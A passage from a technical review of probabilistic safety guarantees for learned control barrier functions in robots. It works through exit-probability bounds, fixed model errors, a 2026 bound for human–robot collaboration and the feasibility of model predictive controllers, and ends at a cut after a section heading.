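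Kaypak and colleagues plot their bounds for 25, 40 and 50 steps during one simulated run of a car-like robot. The version with the hard limit stays close to 1 throughout. The version with the cutoff is close to 0 for 25 steps (half a second) but rises for 40 and 50 steps when the robot is near an obstacle. They attribute this partly to κᴷ. Their model predictive controller, which learns its model, caused no safety violations in the evaluation runs. A controller can keep h well above the lowest path that the condition allows, but the theorem does not take that into account.

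Setting κ = 1 avoids the decay at a high price. The average margin may then never shrink, so a robot that starts with 0.5 m to spare cannot use any of it to approach a person. Cosner and colleagues also cover a condition between the two, which allows an average loss of at most b per step:

E[h(xₖ₊₁) | past] ≥ h(xₖ) − b.

The starting margin in the bound becomes h₀ − bK instead of κᴷh₀. With b = 0.0002, the unicycle may use up 0.2 of its margin over the 1,000 steps, and the Hoeffding-type bound is still about 4 × 10⁻¹².

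### Fixed errors do not average out

The Hoeffding-type and Freedman bounds require shortfalls that average zero given the past. Fresh noise meets this requirement because the next disturbance is unknown until it happens. A trained network's error does not meet it because, once training is over, the error at a given state is the same every time the robot returns to that state.

Suppose a network predicts the next value of h, and the controller uses the prediction to keep h from falling. The prediction is 0.0013 too high across half of the state space and 0.0013 too low across the other half. Over the whole space, the errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0013, the same as the unicycle's noise. Putting them into the Hoeffding-type formula would give an exit probability of 3 × 10⁻³². But if the robot spends its run in the half where the prediction is too high, h can fall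 by 0.0013 at every step even without noise, and the margin of 0.5 is gone after 382 steps.

Errors at successive steps remain dependent even when the unicycle moves. It travels at most 0.03 m per step, and Lipschitz bounds on h and its learned approximation keep the error from changing much over that distance. Successive errors are therefore often similar and may keep the same sign for a long time. The heavy payload also makes successive errors similar, because every step of weakened braking reduces h.

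A fixed error therefore has to come out of the margin before the noise formula is applied. How much to subtract depends on where the error enters:

- If the learned barrier ĥ differs from h by at most e, and the controller keeps the average of ĥ from falling, the engineer subtracts e once. The bound becomes exp(−(ĥ₀ − e)²/(2KL²σ²)), where ĥ₀ is the starting value of ĥ and L its Lipschitz constant. For ĥ₀ = 0.5 and e = 0.05, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶.
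- If the predicted change in the barrier is wrong by up to r at each step, the engineer subtracts K·r. With K = 1,000, an r of 0.0005 uses up the whole margin of 0.5. That is less than 2% of the distance the unicycle can travel in one step.

Kaypak and colleagues treat model error in this second way. If the error in the predicted mean of the next state is at most ε_μ and the error in its predicted spread is at most ε_q, the barrier condition can fall short by as much as L(ε_μ + ε_q). The controller must leave at least that much slack at every step for the exit-probability theorems to apply. Kaypak and colleagues also state that the bounds carry over to the physical safe set only if the learned safe set lies inside it. Neither theorem gives a way to check this.

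Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, certify the trained network itself, so they don't need to compare it with a true h. Their barrier function is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 in the unsafe region, so high values mean danger. If the function is at most B₀ at the starting states and rises by at most b per step on average, the probability of failure within K steps is at most B₀ + bK. They prove these conditions region by region, much as Vertovec and colleagues do.

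For a vehicle model, a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons certified a safety probability of 87%. The sum-of-squares method either certified 0% or ran out of computing resources. The remaining 13% is an upper limit on the risk, and the actual risk may be much lower because the proof may be loose.

### Limiting the probability at each step

A controller can also limit the chance of a bad step directly, instead of constraining the average of h. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require that, at every state in the safe set,

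P(h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ κ·h(xₖ)) ≥ 1 − p.

If h is non-negative and this event happens, h is non-negative at the next step too. The robot therefore stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᴷ. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%, p must be about 10⁻⁵, nearly the same as under the union bound.

κᴷ does not appear in this result. Take the unicycle's noise again, with κ = 0.95. To reach p = 10⁻⁵, it is enough that the expected next value of h exceeds κ·h by 4.8 standard deviations, or about 0.0063. That small addition at each step stops the expected margin from decaying to zero, and it levels off at 0.126 or higher. The run then has a guaranteed risk of at most 1%, where the condition on the average gave no useful limit. But the controller needs an input that raises h by 0.0063 on average at the boundary of the safe set. The exact stopping-distance barrier has no such input if the robot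 can only brake, because full braking keeps h constant.

The distribution of the noise is usually unknown, so Mestres and colleagues derive four conditions that imply the probabilistic one:

- The Markov condition uses the mean of h(xₖ₊₁) − κ·h(xₖ) and an upper limit on it. The mean must be at least 1 − p times the limit, which is extremely demanding when p is small.
- The Cantelli condition uses the mean and the variance. For p = 0.1, the mean must be at least 3 standard deviations above zero, and for p = 10⁻⁵ at least 316.
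- The Hoeffding condition estimates the mean from noise samples and adds an allowance for sampling error. It then has to meet the same demanding requirement as the Markov condition.
- The scenario condition requires the chosen input to work for every sampled disturbance. It needs no assumption about the noise distribution, but it does need a convexity condition on the barrier and the dynamics.

The last two hold only with confidence 1 − β for each state, and the paper adds up the risks over K steps to get a confidence of 1 − Kβ. This sum seems to need more justification, because the confidence level applies to a state fixed in advance, but the controller reuses the same noise samples throughout the run, so the states it reaches depend on those samples. Drawing fresh samples at every step would fix this.

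Mestres and colleagues tested the conditions on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor, with 400 runs of 20 steps for each setting. They chose p = 0.1, which guarantees only that at most 88% of runs fail. The observed failure rates were far lower for all four conditions. As noise increased, the stricter conditions were the first to leave no permissible input, at standard deviations from 0.03 for the Markov condition to 0.21 for the scenario condition. A filter that constrained only the average remained feasible up to 0.25, but Mestres and colleagues report that it did not meet the prescribed safety level. With the κ of 0.01 used in these tests, that filter had no useful guarantee over 20 steps. The scenario filter took 80 ms per step, against less than 4 ms for the others. A later paper, *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier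 Functions* (2025), builds filters from barriers made of flat pieces to keep the computation manageable.

In a hardware test, a four-legged robot had to cross a slanted, slippery ramp in a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. The Hoeffding filter used disturbances recorded over 5,000 earlier steps. The robot stayed in the safe set on four of five runs with this filter, but consistently left it without a filter or with one that ignored the noise. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, which could be as high as 66% at 95% confidence.

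## What does the 2026 bound for human–robot collaboration show?

Urrea-Onate (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Learned Control Barrier Functions*, proposes a single formula that turns a network's approximation error into a probability of failure for a robot that works with people. The paper appeared in the journal *Mathematics* on 31 January 2026, and its only author works in the electrical engineering department of the University of Santiago of Chile. The framework trains a network with a limited Lipschitz constant as a barrier and uses it inside a model predictive controller that pursues several objectives at once. With K for the number of control steps, where the paper has T, the bound is

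P(violation) ≤ K·δ_local + exp(−h_min²/(2L²Kσ²)).

The abstract doesn't define the symbols or give values for K, L, h_min or δ_local. The meanings below are inferred from the inequalities that the two terms resemble, and the values for those four quantities are assumed.

### Two known inequalities in one formula

L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and σ is the size of the approximation error, which the abstract reports in metres. h_min is probably the smallest margin from which a run may start. δ_local is probably the chance that some local guarantee, such as the barrier condition, fails at a single step.

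The first term then has the form of a union bound, which adds up the risk over K steps. With δ_local = 10⁻⁴, it is 5% over 500 steps and reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds at 50 steps per second. To keep it at 10⁻³ over 500 steps, δ_local must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. A held-out test supporting that value at β = 10⁻⁶ would need 6.9 million clean states, drawn from the distribution of states that the robot visits.

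The second term is the Hoeffding-type bound on accumulated noise, with h_min as the starting margin. Kaypak and colleagues' theorem has the same two-part structure, with a concentration inequality for ordinary steps and a union bound for exceptional ones. The Hoeffding-type bound applies only when the shortfalls average zero given the past and are rarely much larger than Lσ. A proof of the 2026 bound must therefore derive or assume both properties for the approximation error.

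The formula also omits κ, the constant that sets how much of its margin the robot may use up at each step. This is correct if the controller keeps the average of the barrier from falling (κ = 1), or if h_min already allows for the decay in margin. Otherwise the bound is too optimistic. With κ = 0.95, a starting margin of 0.5 m counts as only 0.14 m after 25 steps, and with σ = 0.047 m and L = 1 the exponential term is 0.63, compared with 0.10 for κ = 1.

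### Half a metre of margin

The measured error is σ = 0.047 m. Suppose L = 1 and h_min = 0.5 m, a generous margin for a robot that hands parts to a person. At 50 steps per second, the exponential term alone has the following values. The last column gives the starting margin that would reduce it to 10⁻³.

| Steps K | Duration | Exponential term | Margin needed for 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 s | 0.0008 | 0.49 m |
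| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.10 | 0.87 m |
| 50 | 1 s | 0.32 | 1.24 m |
| 500 | 10 s | 0.89 | 3.9 m |
| 180,000 | 1 hour | 0.9997 | 74 m |

The braking robot from the earlier examples takes half a second to stop from 1 m/s. For that single manoeuvre, the formula allows a 10% chance of failure. For ten seconds of work it allows 89%, which is close to vacuous, and the first term still has to be added. A margin of 3.9 m would fix this, but a person can't practically collaborate with the robot from that far away.

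These figures use the measured error. An engineer who issues a guarantee before the robot runs has to use the paper's theoretical limit of 0.05 m, which raises the term to 0.14 for 25 steps and 0.90 for 500. The term depends just as much on L. With the exact braking barrier's L of about 1.41, the term for 25 steps is 0.32.

Reducing the error helps a great deal, because σ is squared inside an exponential. If the margin stays at 0.5 m and the run at 500 steps, σ has to be about 6 mm, an eighth of the measured error, for the term to reach 10⁻³.

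### What the 4.7 centimetres measure

The calculation treats σ as if it were fresh noise. The abstract calls it an approximation error, though, and a trained network's errors are fixed. What a σ of 0.047 m implies for a robot with a margin of 0.5 m depends heavily on which kind of quantity it is:

| If 0.047 m is… | Consequence |
|---|---|
| the largest error in ĥ at any state | At least 0.453 m of the starting margin is real, and the error doesn't accumulate |
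| fresh random noise in h at each step | The exponential term applies: 0.10 for 25 steps, 0.89 for 500 |
| a constant error in the predicted change of h | The margin can be gone after 11 steps, or 0.22 s |
| a typical error over a set of test states | No limit follows for any particular run |

If 0.047 m were the largest error, the exponential term would be far too pessimistic. A constant margin of 0.047 m would then make a probabilistic bound unnecessary, as long as the controller could still meet the barrier condition.

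The symbol σ and the phrase "measured approximation error" suggest a typical error instead, such as a root-mean-square average. Such an average can be small even when the error is large at a few states. A network that is exact at 99% of the test states and wrong by 0.47 m at the other 1% has a root-mean-square error of 0.047 m, the same as a network that is wrong by 0.047 m everywhere. By Chebyshev's inequality, a network with this root-mean-square error could be wrong by the whole margin of 0.5 m at up to 0.88% of the states. If those states lie where the robot and the person usually meet, the robot will visit them far more often than 0.88% of the time.

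If σ is a standard deviation, the bound has a further gap, because σ then measures only the spread of the error around its mean. If a network overestimates the safety margin by 0.2 m at every state, its error has a standard deviation of zero. The formula's exponential term would then be zero, even though the robot consistently comes 0.2 m too close.

The robot's movement doesn't make these errors independent from step to step, because errors at successive steps tend to be similar. Suppose the error stays the same for five steps (a tenth of a second) and then takes a new, independent value. The accumulated variance is then five times as large, and the exponential term for 25 steps rises from 0.10 to 0.64. A proof could include such a correlation time, but the published formula doesn't.

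A Gaussian assumption is hard to defend for errors as large as 0.5 m, which is more than ten standard deviations from the mean. The assumption would make such errors negligibly likely, but *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, shows that widely used uncertainty models can be very inaccurate when they predict rare events.

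A calibrated margin is a better-founded alternative for robots around people. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines barrier functions with conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an expected loss. It bounds the error in the barrier's value by a calibrated margin that holds with a stated probability, without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. The margin's failure probability would belong in the first term of the 2026 bound, which grows with the number of steps. If the margin fails with a probability of 1% at each step, the union bound over 500 steps is 5, and a probability bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

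### Rescaling the barrier changes the answer

Another difficulty is that L depends on the scale of ĥ. Dividing every output of ĥ by 10 does not change the robot's behavior, because the barrier is zero at the same states and the filter accepts the same inputs, but it makes both the margin h_min and the Lipschitz constant L ten times smaller. If σ is the error in ĥ, it shrinks by the same factor.

In the formula, h_min² falls by a factor of 100 and L²σ² falls by a factor of 10,000, so the exponent grows a hundredfold. For 500 steps, the exponential term drops from 0.89 to about 0.00001, although the robot and the network are the same. A valid failure probability can't depend on the scale of the barrier.

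The inconsistency disappears if σ is an error in the state, such as the measured position of the robot or the person. Rescaling ĥ then does not change σ, and L converts the error in the state into an error in the barrier, as it does in the derivation of the Hoeffding-type bound. If σ is instead the error in ĥ itself, the exponent should be −h_min²/(2Kσ²), without L. The numbers in the table above are the same for both versions because they use L = 1.

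The abstract's figure in metres doesn't show whether σ is an error in position or in ĥ, because a barrier based on distance is also measured in metres. An engineer applying the bound should first check how the theorem defines σ, particularly if the network has a small Lipschitz constant. With L = 0.5, the term for 25 steps falls to about 0.0001, but that improvement is not real if σ is the error in ĥ.

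### Where the formula is useful

To its credit, the Urrea-Onate paper lets anyone carry out these checks. It gives an inequality with five quantities that an engineer can try to measure or bound, and it reports a measured value for the most important one. An engineer can put in numbers for a particular robot and quickly find out whether the guarantee excludes anything. Many papers on learned barriers instead offer a simulation in which nothing went wrong and a theorem about an ideal function that the network only approximates.

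In the formula, halving σ, halving L and doubling h_min all have the same effect on the exponential term. Each allows a run four times as long without changing that term's value. A designer can use this to choose between a better sensor, a smoother network and a wider margin.

If the disturbance is fresh noise and σ is small, the bound can be very strong, as it was for the simulated unicycle. The second term is a standard inequality that is valid when its assumptions hold. The weak point is using a network's approximation error as the inequality's input.

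For some controllers the bound may be much too cautious. The K in the exponent comes from letting disturbances to the margin accumulate over the whole run without correction. If the controller instead restores the margin after each disturbance, so that the expected next value is at least 0.5 m at every step, then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.047 m has a chance below 3 × 10⁻²⁵ per step of taking the margin below zero. The union bound over 500 steps is then about 10⁻²². A robot that can back away from a person could come close to this, but one that can only brake could not. This calculation, too, covers only noise and not an error that persists.

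### Sixteen times the data, eight times the computation

Urrea-Onate's second result is a sample complexity analysis "proving O(N^(−1/4)) safe set expansion", where N is presumably the number of training samples. This probably means that the gap between the set the network certifies and the full safe set shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4). Halving the gap would then take 16 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth would take 10,000 times as much. By comparison, the ε from a clean held-out test halves when the number of test states doubles.

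An N^(−1/4) rate often comes from taking the square root of a bound on the average squared error, since such bounds commonly shrink as N^(−1/2). If σ shrinks at this rate, reducing it from 0.047 m to the 6 mm that the 500-step example requires would take about 3,700 times the original training data. A designer who started with 20,000 samples would need some 75 million.

The exponent in O(N^(−1/4)) doesn't depend on the dimension of the state, which is an advantage over covering arguments, where the sample count does. But the O-notation omits a constant, which may well depend on the dimension. Without that constant, nobody can calculate how many samples a particular arm requires.

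The third result is that computing time grows as H³m³, where H is the planning horizon in steps and m is probably the number of inputs, for example one for each motor. Computing time usually grows this way when solving a dense system of equations with H·m unknowns. Doubling either H or m multiplies it by eight.

The paper reports a mean solution time of 16.2 ms. At 50 Hz, the controller has 20 ms per step, which leaves 3.8 ms on average. If the cubic rule holds exactly, the horizon can grow by only about 7% before the average reaches the 20 ms limit. Moving from a six-jointed to a seven-jointed arm would raise the average to about 26 ms, which is too slow. Doubling the horizon would raise it to 130 ms, or fewer than eight plans per second.

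An average solution time below 20 ms also does not show how often a single step takes longer. If 90% of the steps took 15 ms and the other 10% took 27 ms, the mean would be 16.2 ms, but the controller would miss its 20 ms deadline five times a second. For a safety function, the longest solution time and what the robot does when no new plan arrives in time matter more than the mean.

### Less conservatism and more hypervolume

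Urrea-Onate reports 52% less conservatism than with hand-built barriers. Conservatism can mean several things here, such as the share of safe states that a barrier wrongly excludes (which might fall from 25% to 12%) or the extra distance that the robot keeps from the person. In the first case, the reduction may not make the robot less safe, because a better approximation recovers states that were always safe.

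In the second case, the improvement may use up the margin the bound depends on. If h_min shrinks by 52%, from 0.5 m to 0.24 m, the exponential term for 25 steps rises from 0.10 to 0.59. The result also depends on how carefully the comparison barrier was designed. A rule that keeps the robot a fixed distance away at every speed is easy to improve on, but an exact stopping-distance barrier leaves no room for improvement.

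The paper also reports a 21% larger Pareto hypervolume, a measure of how well a controller balances competing objectives such as speed and a person's comfort. A solution is Pareto optimal if no objective can improve without making another one worse. The hypervolume is the size of the region, measured from a chosen reference point, that these solutions match or beat. With two objectives, a gain of 10% in each raises it by 21%, because 1.1² is 1.21. With three objectives, a gain of about 6.6% in each gives the same increase. The hypervolume measures the quality of the work rather than its safety, and it is most useful for comparing controllers within one study because the percentage changes with the reference point.

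### 3.6 hours without a violation

The main evidence for safety is an "experimental validation" of 648,000 time steps, with a success rate of 99.8% and zero violations. At 50 steps per second, that is 3.6 hours of operation.

If violations arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 3.6 hours is e^(−3.6λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 0.83. On that assumption, the experiment shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.83 violations per hour. A robot at that limit would average between six and seven violations in an eight-hour shift. Standards for machinery require rates much lower than one violation per thousand hours, and showing even that rate in the same way would take about 3,000 hours without a violation, or 125 days of running around the clock.

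Even this modest limit assumes independent trials, but steps within a run resemble each other, and so do runs with the same person and task. If the 3.6 hours consisted of 20 different situations repeated many times with little variation, the experiment would contain closer to 20 independent trials. Twenty trials without a failure limit the failure probability in a new situation only to about 14%.

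The experiment still gives a better guarantee than the formula does under the assumptions above. The 648,000 steps make 1,296 runs of ten seconds each. If the exponential term of 0.89 were the real failure probability, about 1,157 of these runs would have failed. None did, so if the runs were independent, the failure probability per run is below 0.23% at 95% confidence, almost 400 times lower than the exponential term. The result is consistent with the theorem but does little to test it, because a limit of 89% is so high. A sharper test would raise the noise or shrink the margin until violations occurred, then compare their frequency with the bound, as Cosner and colleagues did in simulation for their own inequality.

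The success rate was 99.8% with zero violations, so success and safety must be separate measures. If success means that the robot finished its task, a few trials presumably ended with the robot stopped or the task incomplete. A single failure in 400 to 666 trials would round to 99.8%. If success instead means that the optimiser found a solution at a given control step, it found none at about 1,300 of the 648,000 steps. The second possibility would matter more for safety, because the robot's behaviour at those steps would depend on a backup rule, not the barrier.

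The violation count also depends on how the experiment defined a violation. If a violation means that ĥ became negative, the count misses every unsafe state that the network classified as safe. An independent measurement of the distance between the robot and the person would catch these cases.

The abstract doesn't indicate whether the trials used a physical robot, a human participant or a simulator. Urrea-Onate's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), under the name Claudio Urrea, lists another 2026 paper on human–robot collaboration whose title describes it as simulation-based, with 1,000 episodes in a digital twin (a software model of the workplace). That doesn't settle the question for this paper, and the difference is large because a simulator tests the controller against its designer's own idea of how people move. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) reports tests in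 several settings on a UR5e, a six-jointed industrial arm. In its method, a neural network learns a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the robot is from settling, and a Chernoff bound, another concentration inequality, limits how often the expected decay fails.

There is no sign yet of an independent replication. A search by title finds only records of the paper itself, but it could miss a study that tested the bound under a different title. The curriculum vitae, dated July 2026, lists no later paper with a title that refers to the bound. A partial replication would take little work. Someone with the trained network could measure its largest error on fresh states, check whether the errors at successive steps are correlated, and recompute the bound with the result.

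## Does the guarantee hold inside a model predictive controller?

The exit-probability theorems assume that every input the robot applies satisfies the barrier condition. A model predictive controller chooses each input by searching many possible plans for the one with the highest reward. This search may find no input that satisfies the condition, and when it does find one, it tends to select plans that pass the barrier check only because the learned barrier ĥ is wrong.

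### Where the barrier enters the plan

A planner can impose the barrier condition at every predicted step, impose it only at the first, or ignore it and leave a safety filter to correct the planned input. The controller applies only the first input of each plan, so the safety proof needs the condition only at the first step. If ĥ is a valid barrier and the model is right, all three arrangements keep the robot safe. If ĥ is not valid, they behave differently because the robot can reach a state where no input satisfies the condition.

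Suppose the braking robot's ĥ measures only the clearance, d − 0.3 m, with κ = 0.8 and a step of 0.1 s. At 0.80 m and 1 m/s, ĥ is 0.5. If the robot holds its speed, it reaches 0.70 m with ĥ = 0.4, which just satisfies the condition, so a planner that constrains only the first step allows this. At the next step ĥ must be at least 0.32, but even full braking leaves it at 0.31. A planner that imposes the condition on two or more predicted steps rules out holding speed and brakes at 0.80 m. If the robot keeps braking, every later step also satisfies the condition.

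In *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, Shi, Wen and Liu (2026) tested this choice on a simulated quadrotor. The same hand-derived barrier lost its safety margin when they imposed it at one predicted step instead of 20. They note that a one-step filter rejects an input only once the robot has reached the state where it must be rejected. With a filter after planning, the planner also doesn't account for the constraint, so it may keep proposing the same blocked path.

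*Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical alternative that requires only the last predicted state to lie in the safe set. A safe continuation then exists when the plan ends, but the earlier steps need their own clearance constraints.

### Tightening the constraint

Kaypak and colleagues' controller, PECTS (Probabilistic Ensembles with CBF-constrained Trajectory Sampling), is given neither the dynamics nor the safe set in advance. It trains ĥ on sensor readings that label nearby states as safe or unsafe. It also trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean μ and a spread s for the next state. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

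The planner needs the average of ĥ over the possible next states, and estimating it by sampling would be slow. The Lipschitz constant L gives a cheap lower limit. At a distance r from μ, ĥ is at least ĥ(μ) − L·r, and the average distance is at most s, so

E[ĥ(next state)] ≥ ĥ(μ) − L·s.

PECTS therefore imposes a tighter constraint at every predicted step:

ĥ(μ) − L·s ≥ κ·ĥ(x).

The slack is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. The true barrier condition holds if the slack is at least the model error, L(ε_μ + ε_q), where ε_μ and ε_q bound the errors in the predicted mean and spread. Training encourages this by penalising visited states with too little slack, but neither the method nor agreement within the ensemble establishes ε_μ or ε_q. For example, if all the data come from a robot without a payload, every network predicts the same braking, which is wrong once the robot carries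 a load.

For the simulated unicycle, L is 1, κ is 0.95 and the true spread is about 0.0013. At ĥ = 0.5, the tightening only raises the lowest allowed ĥ(μ) from 0.475 to 0.476. Below ĥ ≈ 0.026, however, the tightening exceeds the 5% loss that κ permits, so the robot must increase its safety margin.

This may help explain why the simulated robots stayed safe even though the theorem's bound for κ = 0.95 is almost 1 over a long run. If ĥ is nearly linear over the scale of the noise, its average is close to ĥ(μ), and L·s acts as extra margin. The expected value of ĥ then levels off at 0.026 or higher, more than six times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. A persistent model error of 0.0013 m per step would cancel that margin. The unicycle travels at most 0.03 m per step, so a 4% error in predicting that distance would be enough.

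### How PECTS searches for a plan

PECTS draws a batch of input sequences around its previous plan and simulates each one with several particles, which are copies of the robot with different random disturbances. At each step, a randomly chosen network from the ensemble predicts each particle's next state. If any particle violates the tightened constraint at any step, the optimiser replaces the inputs up to that step with the beginning of a safe sequence from the same batch. It keeps the later inputs, so the batch stays varied.

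The optimiser then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. It draws and checks a second batch of sequences around this average, then applies the first input of the best one. It does not apply the average itself because the average of two safe sequences can be unsafe. If one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average may hit it.

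Yin and colleagues use a similar replacement scheme but do apply the average. They acknowledge that the average can violate the barrier constraint unless the permitted inputs form a convex set, which is unrealistic around obstacles. In one simulated driving test, their scheme needed 40 sampled plans to match the collision rate of ordinary sampling with 190. They also use the more pessimistic of ĥ and the known clearance, so a state that already violates the constraint cannot count as safe.

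If every sequence in the batch fails at the same predicted step, PECTS resets the plan to zero and starts again. After five failed attempts, it enters recovery mode, which drops the hard barrier constraint and ignores the task. The optimiser searches for inputs that maximise the expected sum of the constraint margins along the plan, with more weight on earlier steps. This is a sensible way to regain feasibility, but the exit-probability theorems do not cover a run that includes recovery steps, because the barrier condition may fail at each of them.

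### What the simulations found

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS in simulation on a unicycle, a car-like robot and a robot that controls its acceleration in two directions. Each robot had to follow a circular path between walls in one task and reach a goal among obstacles in another. PECTS was compared with four baselines. PETS+SC is a similar planner that uses a learned safety classifier and a large penalty in place of the barrier. The other three are reinforcement learning methods without a planner, and they trained for 5,000 episodes, compared with 500 for the two planners. The researchers trained five policies per method and task and ran each policy on the same 200 episodes.

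| Method | Safe episodes across the six tasks | Goals reached: unicycle, car, acceleration-controlled robot |
|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 100% in every task | 99.9%, 98.0%, 100% |
| PETS+SC | 89.5% to 100% | 90.8%, 77.4%, 99.5% |
| PPO-Lag | 84.8% to 100% | 89.8%, 3.4%, 99.3% |
| CPO | 94.7% to 100% | 44.2%, 0.3%, 100% |
| CUP | 76.6% to 91% | 84.1%, 4.5%, 98% |

PETS+SC also had no safety violations in five of the six tasks, and it earned higher rewards than PECTS on all three circular paths. The barrier's clearest safety benefit was in the car's circle task, where only 89.5% of PETS+SC's episodes were safe. If the 1,000 episodes per task were independent, observing no violations would put the failure rate below about 0.3% per episode at 95% confidence. The episodes were not fully independent, because the five policies shared the same 200 episodes.

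PECTS sometimes found no permissible plan early in training, but this became rare and did not happen in the final evaluation. In the experiments with the acceleration-controlled robot, the simulated sensor enlarges the robot's body in proportion to the square of its approach speed before labeling a state. The enlargement has the same form as the stopping distance v²/(2a), so the labels already contained part of what the barrier had to learn. Kaypak and colleagues list the need for such complex sensors as a limitation.

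### Optimisation favours errors in ĥ

A PAC test of ĥ draws states at random, whereas a planner selects them for high reward. Suppose one candidate plan in a thousand passes through a region that ĥ wrongly labels safe, and that such plans earn the highest reward. A planner that draws 500 new candidates at each step has a 39% chance of finding at least one of these plans. After ten steps, or 0.2 s at 50 steps per second, the chance that it has found and started to follow one is over 99%.

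Recovery mode has the same problem because it maximises margins computed from ĥ. If 500 candidate states are equally safe and the errors in ĥ are independent with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the candidate with the highest ĥ looks about 3 cm safer than it is.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) says probabilistic guarantees become void when the environment or the way of interacting with it changes the distribution of states. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) gives an example from power grids. Operators want to skip detailed checks of equipment failures that a fast model scores as harmless, and they calibrate the cutoff on historical data. When a learned controller pushes the grid into more stressed conditions, the same score corresponds to a higher risk, and the skipped cases cause more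 violations than the certificate allows. Reweighting the old data could correct this, but only if the operators knew how much more likely each condition had become. The paper's method is to draw a new sample from the grid's current operating conditions.

### States with no escape

Shi and colleagues show how a barrier can certify a state as safe when no safe input exists from it. A quadrotor brakes by tilting until its thrust points away from the obstacle. If the thrust points straight at the obstacle, the quadrotor must turn through 90 degrees before it can slow down. At the 3.05 radians per second they measured, the turn takes about half a second, and at 5 m/s the quadrotor covers 2.6 m in that time. A stopping-distance barrier ignores the turn, so it underestimates the distance needed to stop by at least this much.

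With a stopping-distance barrier imposed over the full planning horizon, 15% and 25% of simulated episodes failed in the two scenarios that entered this gap. The paper's own barrier also depends on the previously applied input, and the planner that used it completed every episode. Both barriers were derived by hand, but a network that receives only position and velocity would have the same gap, even with more training data, because its input is identical for states that differ only in thrust direction.

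A planner can also lose feasibility when ĥ is wrong by a few centimetres near the boundary, or when a gust moves the robot outside the set where ĥ is non-negative.

### Testing the states the controller visits

One way to address the shift in visited states is to retrain on those states. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) applies this to a network that imitates a model predictive controller. Small imitation errors take the vehicle to states missing from the original data, where the network makes larger errors. The method runs the network, computes the original controller's action at each visited state, and adds the results to the training data. Only policies that pass a certification step may drive the vehicle during this data collection.

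Retraining changes the controller, which again changes the states it visits, so the old test results no longer apply. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) keeps a guarantee valid after an update by bounding the worst-case distribution shift and using a more robust form of conformal prediction. For example, if an update can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, a 99% guarantee becomes a 94% guarantee. The method therefore works better with small updates.

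An engineer can instead certify complete closed-loop runs, as Rickard and colleagues do for a fixed controller. Each run includes the planner's search, its exploitation of errors in ĥ and any time in recovery mode. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) certifies a learned controller this way, drawing a random system, cost and starting state for each run and bounding the probability of a violation. The certificate covers only the simulated length of the run. It extends further only if the controller switches to an exact optimal controller, which requires knowledge of the real system. For a physical robot, the number of runs needed is again the main obstacle.

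### Backup manoeuvres and softened constraints

A backup plan provides an input when the planner finds none, which retraining and whole-run testing cannot do. Before the controller applies an input, it checks that a fixed manoeuvre, such as full braking, would still keep the robot safe from the resulting state. If the check fails, the controller instead starts the manoeuvre immediately, while the manoeuvre still works.

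*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) compares a learned barrier with a hand-designed one on a planar aircraft and a quadrotor. None of the 118 fast starting states that the learned barrier classified as safe led to a collision. Almost all the collisions in its fast-start runs, including 115 of 126 on the planar aircraft, began in states where braking could not prevent a collision. A cautiously tuned hand-designed barrier with a backup check was equally safe in these tests, but the learned barrier had an advantage in which states it admitted.

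With a slack variable in the barrier constraint, the planner always returns an input, but repeated violations of the original constraint can let ĥ fall far below zero, as in the earlier relaxed-filter example.

### A network that predicts the smallest violation

*Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) uses the slack as a barrier. At a given state, an optimiser finds the plan that violates the constraints least over the next 50 steps and ends in a known safe set. The constraints tighten slightly along the plan. The predictive barrier is that plan's total violation, so it is zero where a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. A filter that makes this value decrease at every step brings the system back to the safe set after a disturbance.

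Computing the exact value during operation is slow, so Didier and colleagues train a network on 10.9 million precomputed examples. They assume that the network is wrong by at most ε at any state. The filter demands the largest decrease in the network's value that any input can achieve, so it always has a solution. Errors of up to ε at the present and next states can make the best available decrease look 2ε too small. Converting the network's decrease back into a true decrease can lose another 2ε. The true barrier therefore changes by at most

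−γ(r) + 4ε

in one step, where r is the distance from the safe set and γ is an increasing function. If γ(r) = r/2 and ε = 0.01, for example, the filter guarantees progress only at distances above 0.08.

The theorem shows that, if ε is small enough, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set. It does not give a probability of violation or a limit on the time spent outside the set. In a simulated driving example, networks with large errors no longer brought the car back within its constraints. Didier and colleagues suggest estimating ε from sampled states, which makes the guarantee statistical again and again raises the question of which states to sample. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the analysis to external disturbances. The system's eventual distance from the safe set then depends on the size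 of both the disturbances and the approximation errors.

### A limit on the average number of violations

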